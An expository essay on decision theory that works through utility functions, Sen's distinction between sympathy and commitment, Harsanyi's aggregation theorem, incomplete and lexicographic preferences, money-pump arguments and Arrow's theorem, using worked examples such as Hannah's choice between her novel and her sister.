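| Friend cured, agent distressed | 1 | 0 |
| Friend ill, agent calm | 0 | 1 |
| Friend ill, agent distressed | 0 | 0 |

Before the pill, Ruth and Owen could only bring about the outcomes in the top and bottom rows, where their numbers agree. The pill makes the third row available. The second row would matter if the friend were about to move abroad and they would never hear whether the treatment had worked, so both would go on worrying. Ruth would then still have a reason to pay for the treatment, but Owen would not.

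In Batson's experiment with Elaine, the chance to leave served the same purpose as the pill. But even the finer utilities record only preferences between outcomes, which need not be terminal desires. Ruth might want her friend to recover only so that he can earn the £5,000 he owes her. Her column of utilities would be the same, and to find out whether this was her motive, we would have to see what she does after somebody else has repaid the debt. An egoist might instead suggest that she refuses the pill because she would despise herself for taking it. We could then add self-contempt to the outcomes and offer her a second pill that would remove it. The egoist could answer each such experiment by proposing another selfish motive, although these would presumably get harder to believe after the first few.

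### Utility functions that fit anything

Describing outcomes in more detail also helps explain reasonable choices that look inconsistent. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a group of people who each take a piece of fruit from a basket of apples and mangoes. A woman who prefers mangoes might take one when there are plenty, but take an apple when only one mango is left and someone else has yet to choose. If the outcomes are just "a mango" and "an apple", she prefers each to the other. If "the last mango, taken before someone else has chosen" counts as a separate outcome, her choices are consistent.

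Carried far enough, this repair works for anyone. Let each outcome be a complete history of what an agent did and in what circumstances, and define

u(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually happened, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

A utility function u can assign 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other history. Whatever an agent does, he then maximises u. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap his apple for a mango, another to swap the mango for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for his original apple. He maximises u, and so does a stone that stays where it is. We can't use u to predict whether the man will pay for a fourth swap, because we have to see what he does before we know which history gets the 1.

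To make a claim about utility testable, we have to decide in advance what counts as the same outcome and then use the same function for several choices. The example of the woman with the stream meets this requirement, because we fixed her scale with one point of indifference and the resulting function predicts her choice between any two lotteries over the same outcomes.

People can fail such tests. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a hypothetical choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of the 72, 82% chose the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. This time 83% chose the chance of 2,500.

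If we set u(0) = 0, preferring the certain sum in the original choice means that

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

In the other choice, preferring the 33% chance of 2,500 means 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400). No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so the 61% of people who gave both answers violated independence.

A defender of expected utility could say that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a guaranteed 2,400, and should count as a different outcome. That is plausible, since such a person might well regret the choice. But if we allow every repair like this, we move back towards a utility function that fits any behaviour. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed to distinguish two outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule would probably let us give the last mango its own utility,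 and it would stop us from giving the man with the pennies a new outcome for every swap. It also requires us to decide which preferences are rational before we can test whether someone is maximising utility.

Consistency is harder to test in everyday behaviour than in answers to a questionnaire. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, agrees that the requirement of consistency has "surprising cutting power", but points out that people like variety and that their tastes change. Someone who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may be inconsistent, may be bored with fish, or may have come to prefer lamb. Sen expected a poll of economists to find some who believed the theory could not be refuted, some who believed it could be but hadn't been, and others who believed it was "patently false".

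Inferring what a person wants from her choices is harder still if we allow for mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that AI researchers commonly use for this. In the model, the probability that she makes a choice c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she picks tea over coffee four times in five, β multiplied by the difference in utility between them must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Her choices fit a difference of 1.39 with β at 1 just as well as a difference of 0.69 with β at 2.

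If we let β be negative, the difference could also be −1.39, with β at −1. She would then prefer coffee but tend systematically to choose the drink she likes less. Nobody would believe this, but we can't refute it from her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that preferring simpler models doesn't exclude such hypotheses either. We rule them out because we already assume a good deal about how people think, and because we can ask her.

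### Sen's rational fools

Many economists of Sen's time hoped to do without asking. On the theory of revealed preference, if you choose x when you could have had y, you have "revealed" that you prefer x. The theorist gives x the higher number and calls that number your personal utility. As Sen observes, you can then hardly fail to maximise your own utility unless you are inconsistent, whether you are a "single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". He calls this an "enchanted world of definitions". (He adds that economists are not alone in treating choice as the test of everything. An English literature examination he sat in Calcutta asked him to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom he would choose.)

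Sen was replying to a long tradition that included Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "the first principle of Economics" was that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth thought this was close enough to the truth in war and trade, but not true of people generally. Modern theorists kept his self-interested agent but defended it with definitions that made its factual accuracy irrelevant.

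Sen's main complaint is that economists expect a single ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her opinion of what ought to be done, and describe what she actually chooses. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* quotes him as saying that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", and calling him a "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering."

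#### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people in order to separate choice from welfare. If it makes you sick to know that others are being tortured, you feel sympathy. If knowing this does not make you any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. He thinks acting on sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, because other people's pleasure pleases you and their pain pains you. When you act on a commitment, you may choose an option you expect to be worse for you than another you have. Sen also counts an act as commitment when it happens to be best for you, provided you would still have done it in some circumstances where it was not.

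*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) notes that sympathy need not lead to action. You can be glad that a friend has recovered even if you had nothing to do with it. When sympathy does lead someone to help, it is unclear whether she is trying to make the other person better off, and feels better as a result, or is trying to feel better herself. Peacock concludes that a sympathetic act need not aim at maximising the agent's welfare. He thinks a choice is a commitment because of the agent's reason for making it, not because of the effect she expects it to have on her welfare.

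This seems right, and it makes Ruth hard to classify. She may be as distressed as Owen, and paying for the treatment may leave her better off than anything else she could do. But on Sen's extended definition she still acts from commitment, because she would pay even if a pill had already calmed her. Batson's high-empathy participants may also have been acting from commitment in this sense. The word fits fondness poorly, since Sen was mainly thinking of duty, principle and loyalty to a group. Neither of his two terms obviously covers a plain desire that another person should be well.

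Sen's best-known example is about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. Sen argues that if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing, so his anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment.

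In a chapter about the example, Peacock reports that Geoffrey Brennan was sceptical that it shows this, and offers an account in which the boy is following a norm. Perhaps the boy believes that whoever chooses first ought to leave the better apple, and is angry because the other boy broke a rule that he was prepared to obey himself. In any case, a ranking of who ends up with which apple can't represent his complaint, since he would have ended up with the same apple if he had chosen first. To represent it, we would have to distinguish a small apple that he took from one that the other boy left him.

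#### Rankings of rankings

Harsanyi had already proposed in 1955 that a person has two sets of preferences. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she takes an impersonal view of society, and her subjective preferences are the ones she acts on. Sen thought this was an improvement but still had too little structure. A man who gives up his evenings for his trade union is not taking an impartial view of everybody, and he may not be promoting his own welfare either.

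Sen suggests that we rank the rankings. Suppose a man can spend Saturday sorting tins at a food bank, give the food bank some money, or stay at home. There are six ways to put three options in order, and four of them might describe different things about him:

| What the ranking represents | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| What he thinks morally best (M) | Sort tins, give money, stay home |
| What he would actually choose (C) | Give money, sort tins, stay home |
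| His welfare, including sympathy (A) | Give money, stay home, sort tins |
| His interests apart from sympathy (B) | Stay home, give money, sort tins |

When all three options are open, he gives money, which is also what would be best for him. We discover that choice and welfare come apart only when the food bank has enough money and needs help with the tins. He then goes to sort them, although he would be happier at home. His moral views might rank the rankings themselves in the order M, C, A, B, so that he thinks it better to act as he does than to pursue his own welfare, but better still to put the tins first. (Each ranking here is one swap further from M than the last, but Sen's method does not require that.)

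A ranking of rankings can also represent the wish to have different tastes. Sen's example is "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more." *Amartya Sen's commitments* points out that such a wish can affect behaviour. A person who would enjoy the lamb more may order the vegetarian dish because she would rather be someone who orders it. A record of her meals would look the same if she simply liked vegetables. Sen accepts that observing choices can reveal at most C, and that economists would have to use introspection and conversation to learn about the rest. He also says that his structure is not a theory. It separates the considerations that go into a decision without explaining how people get from them to a choice.

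### Are commitments already in the ranking?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that economists cannot define preferences by choices. Because choices also depend on beliefs, Ron's request for the wrong drug does not show that he prefers to stay ill. But in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Hausman argues that economists should keep a single notion of preference, defined as a person's overall comparative evaluation of her options. In forming that evaluation, she has already taken account of her duties, promises and affections as well as her comfort. In this sense, the man who sorts tins prefers to sort them, so he is not acting against his preferences.

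Hausman's usage is tidier, and Sen can accept it without giving up much. If preferences include commitments, an economist cannot infer from the man's preference for sorting tins that sorting them will make him better off, which is the inference Sen most wanted to prevent. Even if we reserve the word "preference" for the man's overall evaluation, we still need some way to describe his view of what is morally best and his level of welfare.

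Philip Pettit raised a different doubt, also in 2005, about whether people can act on goals that are not their own. Cudd explains the background by separating three assumptions that economists tend to run together when they call people self-interested:

- A person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Her only goal is her own welfare.
- She always chooses so as to advance her own goals, whatever they are.

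Sympathy is incompatible with the assumption that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption. Economists can give up that assumption fairly easily, as Andreoni did when he let a donor care about the total given. Commitment to a cause is incompatible with the claim that her only goal is her own welfare. Sen came to believe that people also violate the assumption that they act only to advance their own goals. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he holds that people can follow rules that take them beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even if those goals already include concern for others. *The Idea of Justice* (2009) gives the example of a passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. His neighbour asks him to pull down the shade so that the neighbour can see a computer game. The passenger does so, although he thinks the game is silly and has no wish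 to promote it.

Pettit accepts that a commitment can modify a person's goals, but doubts that it can displace them. On the usual philosophical account, to act intentionally is to pursue a goal in light of one's beliefs. If the passenger pulls down the shade on purpose, then being considerate, or at least getting the shade down, has become one of his goals. Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If the commitment moves him from outside, his act doesn't express his own agency, but if it moves him from inside, it hasn't displaced his goals. She thinks there is a middle case, "tacit commitments", which regulate what people do without their being conscious of them. People who stand facing the door in a lift may be an example, since few of them could name a goal they pursue by doing so.

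Pettit seems right that, in a minimal sense, anyone who acts deliberately has made the goal his own. But this helps an egoist no more than the ownership argument did, since the passenger's goal can still be that his neighbour gets to play his game.

### What the ranking leaves out

In Hausman's account, a person reaches an overall ranking at the end of deliberation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a model of the preferences alone omits. What the model leaves out depends on whether it ranks the options or their consequences.

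Suppose the man in the bed next to Ron's also has pneumonia and also asks for drug B, but because his religion forbids drug A. The two men rank the drugs identically, yet if a doctor explains that A works better, only Ron will change his mind. We can work out Ron's informed preference only because we know he wants the drug in order to get well, so Harsanyi's theory needs more information than a ranking of drugs contains.

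A utility function over consequences, combined with an agent's beliefs, does contain information about why he acts. Suppose Ron assigns recovery a utility of 1 and continued illness 0, and thinks treatment B has a 90% chance of curing him and treatment A a 30% chance. His expected utility is 0.9 from B and 0.3 from A, so he asks for B. If the doctor convinces him that the true chances are 10% for B and 90% for A, his expected utilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and he asks for A. For his neighbour, recovering by means of A is a different outcome with a utility below zero, so the doctor's figures don't change his choice. The function predicts how each man would respond to new facts because we defined its outcomes in terms of what he cares about, which we had to find out first.

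Regret is harder to represent. Someone who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note has nothing to regret, because the £20 can buy everything the £10 could have. The woman who pays for her brother's cure gives up the chance to clean the stream. She can be sorry about that without thinking she chose wrongly, and she may look for another chance to clean it. Yet we could give the two notes the same utilities as the cure and the stream, so the utilities alone don't show this difference. An economist might lower the cure's utility to account for the pang she will feel when she walks past the dirty water. But she is sorry about the stream rather than the pang, and a pill that removed the pang wouldn't clean the stream.

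## When can many desires be combined into one utility function?

Hannah has a month's leave and two things she wants for their own sake. She wants to finish her novel, and she wants her sister, who has a new baby, to get some rest. She could spend the month writing in a rented cottage, which would finish the novel and do nothing for her sister. She could stay with her sister and not write a word. Or she could take her laptop to her sister's house, where she would write a little between feeds and help less than she meant to. On each desire, we can give the best plan 10 and the worst 0:

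| Plan | Novel | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| A: write in the cottage | 10 | 0 |
| B: look after her sister | 0 | 10 |
| C: try to do both | 4 | 4 |

Each column is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for one desire taken alone. Plan C scores 4 for the novel because, if Hannah cared about nothing else, she would be indifferent between C and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Since she has both desires, any overall utility function for her has to combine the columns.

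### The case for adding

Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that favours adding them. He was thinking of a society and its members, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that the preferences to be combined may also be one person's competing interests. Applied to Hannah, the theorem has three conditions:

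- The preferences she would have if she cared about only one of her desires satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, whichever desire it is.
- Her overall preferences satisfy them too.
- If two options are equally good for each desire taken alone, she is indifferent between them overall. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Her overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant:

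U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

To see why, suppose Hannah might also spend the month in bed with flu, which scores 0 on both desires, and give that an overall utility of 0. Compare plan C with a lottery that offers a 40% chance of A, a 40% chance of B and a 20% chance of flu. The lottery's expected score is 4 on each desire, the same as C's, so by Pareto indifference she must be indifferent between them. Since her overall preferences obey the axioms, the lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, and

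U(C) = 0.4U(A) + 0.4U(B).

If we write U(A) as 10w₁ and U(B) as 10w₂, then U(C) is 4w₁ + 4w₂, which is the weighted sum of C's scores. Similar comparisons fix the utility of any other plan. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later proofs have replaced it.)

The weights come from Hannah's overall preferences. If she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of flu, then 10w₂ = 0.8 × 10w₁, so w₂ = 0.8w₁. The weights also depend on the units. If we scored the novel out of 100, its weight would fall to a tenth, though Hannah would care about it as much as before. A weight therefore doesn't measure how important a desire is in the abstract. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa advise asking people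 to trade definite amounts of one thing against definite amounts of another, not just asking which objective matters more.

Pareto indifference allows a weight to be zero or even negative. Pitis prefers it to stronger conditions because a group might want to count a sociopath's preference for an option against that option. Someone ashamed of his desire for revenge might treat it the same way. To guarantee positive weights, we must also assume that a person prefers any option that is better for one of her desires and no worse for the others.

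Pitis also notes that the theorem assumes everyone agrees about the probabilities. This seriously limits the theorem when the preferences belong to different people, who may disagree about them. It matters less within one person, who normally has one set of beliefs. Even so, wishful thinking might lead her to rate the chances of success higher when she thinks about the novel than when she thinks about her sister.

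Keeney and Raiffa describe a more direct test of whether adding is appropriate. Suppose there is a plan D in which the baby sleeps all day and Hannah scores 10 on both desires. A coin toss between A and B gives her an even chance of 10 on each desire, and so does a coin toss between D and flu. If her utility is a sum, she must be indifferent between the tosses. The general condition, called additive independence, is that her preferences among lotteries depend only on the probabilities of the scores on each desire, not on which scores occur together. Hannah might easily fail this test, because she might prefer the toss between A and B, which guarantees her something to show for the month.

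### A compromise that no weighting selects

Hannah might also prefer plan C, which neglects neither desire completely. No weighted sum with nonnegative weights gives C the highest value. If the novel has weight w and her sister has weight 1 − w, then A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w) and C is worth 4. Whatever w is, either A or B is worth at least 5.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues describe the general problem in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot be improved for one objective without a loss on another. A, B and C are all on it, but on a graph C lies below the straight line from A to B, where the front bends inwards. Maximising a weighted sum never selects an option below such a line. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a single number may not be enough to represent what an agent wants.

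A single utility function can still represent Hannah's choice if it takes the lower of a plan's two scores, min(x, y), instead of adding them. Then A and B get 0, C gets 4, and she chooses C.

When the outcome is uncertain, she can use the lower score in two ways. One is to find the lower score for each outcome and take the average. A coin toss between A and B is then worth 0, because one desire scores 0 however the coin lands. This is ordinary expected utility with min(x, y) as the utility of each outcome, so it satisfies all the axioms, but it violates Pareto indifference. The lottery over A, B and flu has the same expected scores as C, yet the lottery is worth 0 and C is worth 4.

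The other way is to average first and then take the lower expected score. The toss between A and B has expected scores of (5, 5), so it is worth 5, more than A, B or C. This method respects Pareto indifference but breaks the independence axiom. Hannah is indifferent between A and B, both worth 0. By independence, she should remain indifferent if we mix each of them half and half with B. Mixing A with B gives the toss, and mixing B with B gives B, but she prefers the toss to B.

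The economist Peter Diamond defended a preference of this kind in 1967, as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem about societies. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, even if we don't mind who gets it. This is persuasive because the loser can be told that he had a chance. It is less persuasive for desires, because the object of a desire, such as a novel, has no claim to fair treatment.

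Averaging first also causes a problem for Hannah after the coin has landed. If it lands in favour of the cottage, she must choose between A, which is now worth 0, and C, which is worth 4, so she will abandon the result and take C. If she can foresee this, she has no reason to toss the coin. Someone who dislikes leaving any desire wholly unsatisfied therefore does better to apply min(x, y) to the outcomes. She will have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but her expected utility will depend on which desires are satisfied together as well as on how likely each is to be satisfied.

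Keeney and Raiffa use a less extreme formula for desires that interact. If we rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, it is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂,

where the three constants add up to 1. It applies when Hannah's preferences among gambles on one desire don't depend on how well the other is doing. If k₁ and k₂ are 0.7 and k₃ is −0.4, the toss between A and B is worth 0.7 and the toss between D and flu is worth 0.5, so she likes to be sure of something. If k₁ and k₂ are 0.1 and k₃ is 0.8, success with one desire is worth little without some success with the other. A and B are then worth 0.1 each, and C is worth 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.208, so she chooses C.

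#### Desires with different time horizons

Adding can also go wrong when one desire is more impatient than another. Pitis imagines an agent who must choose every day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5 and a day's work 0.3, but each day of delay halves the value of play and takes only a tenth off the value of work. If we add the two, the possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Value today |
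|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and plays again. As a result, the agent never starts work and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Each day this agent maximises one utility function, but it doesn't have a single utility function over its lifetime, because the function it uses tomorrow ranks tomorrow's options differently from the one it uses today. To keep to the plan, it has to remember that a day has passed and continue discounting from the first day. Tomorrow's play would then count for half its original value and tomorrow's work for nine tenths, so the agent would start work.

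### When one desire has absolute priority

Suppose Hannah always prefers whichever plan is better for her sister, however small the difference, and considers the novel only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. If she applies the rule to expected scores, her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate the continuity axiom.

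She is choosing among three plans. The first scores 5 for her sister and 10 for the novel, the second scores 5 for each, and the third scores 0 for her sister and 10 for the novel. She prefers them in that order. Continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between the second plan and a gamble that gives her the first with probability p and the third otherwise. But the gamble's expected score for her sister is 5p. If p is less than 1, that is less than 5, so she refuses the gamble. If p is 1, she is certain to get the first plan, which she prefers to the second, so no value of p makes her indifferent.

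So she would not accept a one-in-a-billion risk to her sister's rest for the sake of the novel. Few people who say their family comes first can mean this, since a parent who drives a child to the cinema accepts a tiny risk to the child's life in return for a pleasant afternoon. Such parents give the child's life a very large weight, which an ordinary utility function can represent.

A true lexicographic ranking may have no utility function even when there is no risk. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose each score can be any real number from 0 to 10 and some function u represents Hannah's ranking. For each sister score s, she prefers a plan with a novel score of 10 to one with a novel score of 0, so u must give the first plan a higher value, leaving a gap between the two values. Any plan with a higher sister score has a value above this gap, so the gaps for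 different values of s cannot overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each s must have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

With a finite number of options and no risk, one utility function can represent a lexicographic ordering, because we can list the options from worst to best and number them. For example, if all the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, then 11 × (sister) + (novel) gives the right ranking, because one extra point for her sister outweighs the largest possible difference in the novel. Vamplew and colleagues' claim that a scalar value cannot represent a lexicographic ordering is true only if there are infinitely many options of the kind in Debreu's example or if the agent faces risk.

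The formula fails when there is risk. It gives 60 to the plan that scores 5 on each desire. A gamble with a 99% chance of scoring 5 for Hannah's sister and 10 for the novel, and a 1% chance of scoring 0 for her sister and 10 for the novel, has an expected value of 0.99 × 65 + 0.01 × 10 = 64.45. An agent maximising the formula would take the gamble, but Hannah would refuse it. Replacing 11 with a larger number reduces the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero.

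### Desires that cannot be compared

So far Hannah has been able to rank her plans. She might instead think hard about A and B, know everything relevant about both, and find that she prefers neither. It is tempting to conclude that she likes them equally. The "small-improvement argument" is a reason to doubt this. Suppose the landlord offers a better desk, which makes the cottage slightly more attractive. Call the improved plan A⁺. The argument then goes:

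1. Hannah does not prefer A to B, or B to A.
2. She prefers A⁺ to A.
3. She does not prefer A⁺ to B.
4. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A⁺ to B, since she prefers it to something she likes just as much as B.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B.

If she neither prefers one plan nor is indifferent between them, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences violate the completeness axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, mention happiness and justice as values that may be incomparable, and report that the mathematician Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments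 published in 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

One could reply that Hannah does prefer one of the plans but has not yet discovered which. If you can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier, adding a handkerchief to one won't help, but one may still be heavier. This explains many hesitations, but it is less plausible when the person knows all the facts and has finished deliberating, because it is hard to see what she would have left to discover.

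Gustafsson and Espinoza attacked the argument itself, claiming that its two main premises conflict. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) argues that cases like Hannah's threaten rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete. If Hannah's preferences were complete, she would be indifferent between A⁺ and B and between B and A, while preferring A⁺ to A, which violates transitivity. If they are incomplete, she can still choose sensibly by taking any option as long as she prefers no other option to it.

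#### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent a gap, since for any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. A set of functions can. Suppose Hannah has no exact weight for the novel, but any weight w from 0.45 to 0.55 seems acceptable to her, with 1 − w for her sister. She prefers one plan to another only if it does better at some of these weights and no worse at any of them. The plans then have these values:

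| Plan | At w = 0.45 | At w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| A⁺ (10.5, 0) | 4.725 | 5.775 |
| B (0, 10) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

She prefers A⁺ to A, and she prefers all three of A, A⁺ and B to C. She has no preference between B and either version of the cottage, because B is better at one end of the range of acceptable weights and worse at the other. If the cottage's novel score rose above 5.5 ÷ 0.45, or about 12.2, she would prefer the cottage to B at every acceptable weight.

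Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version of this in 2004. If an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them even if they are incomplete. The agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's on every function in the set. Aumann had shown in 1962 that, under similar conditions, a single function can be consistent with all the preferences an agent has. In Hannah's case, the function with w = 0.5 would do. But that function also ranks A equal to B and A⁺ above B, although Hannah isn't indifferent between A and B and doesn't prefer A⁺ to B.

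Harsanyi's theorem becomes less informative if the aggregate may have a set of utility functions rather than one. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon described rules for combining preferences in this way in 2015. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) objects that their rules lose an important property of Harsanyi's result, because they let the aggregate have any small enough set of functions.

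### Can someone with gaps be made to pay?

If incomplete preferences reliably cost people money, that would be a reason to avoid having them. In the simplest attempt to show this, Hannah has a booking for the cottage. A travel agent offers to swap it for a train ticket to her sister's, and since she doesn't prefer the cottage to the ticket, she may accept. The agent then offers to return the cottage booking in exchange for the ticket and £10. She doesn't prefer the ticket to the cottage minus £10 either, so she may accept again. She now has what she started with and £10 less.

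She might also refuse the second swap, and then the agent gets nothing for his trouble. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a sequence that is supposed to compel an agent with gaps to pay. Hannah knows from the start that she will get up to four offers, and that accepting any of the first three ends the sequence:

1. Pay £10 and keep the cottage.
2. Pay £20 and keep the cottage.
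3. Take the ticket to her sister's for nothing.
4. Either keep the cottage for nothing, or pay £10 and take the ticket.

She works backwards. At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might choose either option. At the third, she can have the ticket for nothing. She would accept, because declining might lead her to pay £10 for the same ticket and cannot lead to anything she prefers to a free one. At the second offer, she would therefore choose between the cottage minus £20 and a free ticket, and again she might choose either. At the first offer, she pays £10 as a precaution, because declining might cost her £20 and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the cottage minus £10. Yet she could have kept the cottage for nothing by declining three times and then staying put.

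Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the argument is blocked by a rule, due to Thornley, under which an agent never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the simple case, Hannah gives up the cottage for the ticket and then refuses the cottage minus £10, because she has already turned down the same cottage without a fee. In the longer sequence, she would not pay £10 for the ticket at the fourth offer, since she has just turned it down when it was free. Nor would she pay £20 at the second offer after refusing to pay £10 at the first. She can therefore safely decline the first offer, knowing that she will end up with either the cottage or the ticket and pay nothing for it. Petersen formalised a rule of this kind in 2023 and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

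Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming "decision-tree separability", the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. Once Hannah has given up the free cottage, it is a sunk cost and should not influence her, but the rule lets it. Under the rule, two people with the same preferences and options might choose differently because only one of them had turned something down earlier.

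That may look odd, but the money pump was supposed to show that gaps cost money, and someone who follows the rule pays nothing. Calling her irrational anyway requires a separate defence of separability, which seems harder to believe than the claim that one shouldn't throw money away. Gustafsson lists ten assumptions that the argument requires. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses that conclusions reached this way are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He adds that writers on AI safety use the arguments to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave, while most other writers use them to say how agents ought to behave.

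A person's preferences can also be complete even if she has not considered every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, so Hannah need not have stored every ranking, just as a calculator need not store the answer to every sum. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists ask only that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps could be filled without contradiction. Hannah's preferences meet this condition because choosing any single weight from 0.45 to 0.55 would complete them.

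### Desires as voters

If Hannah has no scores, and each of her desires only ranks her options from best to worst, combining them becomes much harder. It is then like combining the ballots of several voters, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of doing this satisfies a short list of apparently modest conditions. With desires in place of voters, and at least three options, they are:

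- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every desire favours x over y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how the desires rank x and y, and not on any third option.
- No desire is a "dictator" whose preferences the overall ranking always follows.

Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, gives an example in which one engineer has to choose between car designs of different power. Three of the designs, which we can call low, middle and high, rank as follows:

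| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Low | Middle | High |
| Power for its weight | Middle | High | Low |
| Cost | High | Low | Middle |

If the engineer prefers whichever design wins on more criteria, he prefers low to middle, middle to high, and high to low. These preferences are cyclical, so no utility function represents them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the mathematician Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this way of choosing explains why people's choices between pairs of options are often cyclical.

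He could instead give each design three points for coming first, two for second and one for third. All three designs then get six points. Gaertner's example also has a fourth design, which comes third on weight, first on power for its weight and last on cost. If we include it and give four points for first place, low and middle get eight points each and high gets seven. High falls behind because of a design the engineer may not intend to build, which violates the condition about third options.

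The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to individuals in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. *Faustian Agents* (Vienneau 2010) explains that a person who judges actions along several dimensions that she cannot measure against each other will in general have no single ranking of outcomes. Each dimension gives her a ranking, and Krause calls her way of choosing among them her "character". Two people could therefore have the same desires and still choose differently. Vienneau warns against choosing by a series of votes between pairs of options, since the result depends on the order. If the engineer compares low with middle and then the winner with high, he ends up with high, but if he starts with middle and high, he ends up with low.

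It is doubtful whether all of Arrow's conditions are appropriate within one person. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the first because a person doesn't need a method that works for every conceivable ranking. Voters can change their minds, but a criterion such as lightness can rank three given cars in only one way. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, replies that the method is meant to work for people with different values. This gives theorists a good reason to want a general method, but it doesn't show that Hannah needs one.

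The ban on dictators is also less compelling here than in politics. A lexicographic ranking, which gives one desire absolute priority, satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions but makes that desire the dictator. A woman who always puts her sister first isn't doing anything unjust, even if few people are so single-minded.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's conclusion by using more information. A weighted sum depends on how much better one option is than another, and on how much a point on one scale is worth on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Amartya Sen's finding that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences is not enough unless we can also compare one voter's with another's. For a single person, we can infer the comparison from her choices, as we did when Hannah valued B at an 80% chance of A, but only if she has already formed an overall preference. If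 she is still wondering how many chapters her sister's rest is worth, she can't use this method to decide.

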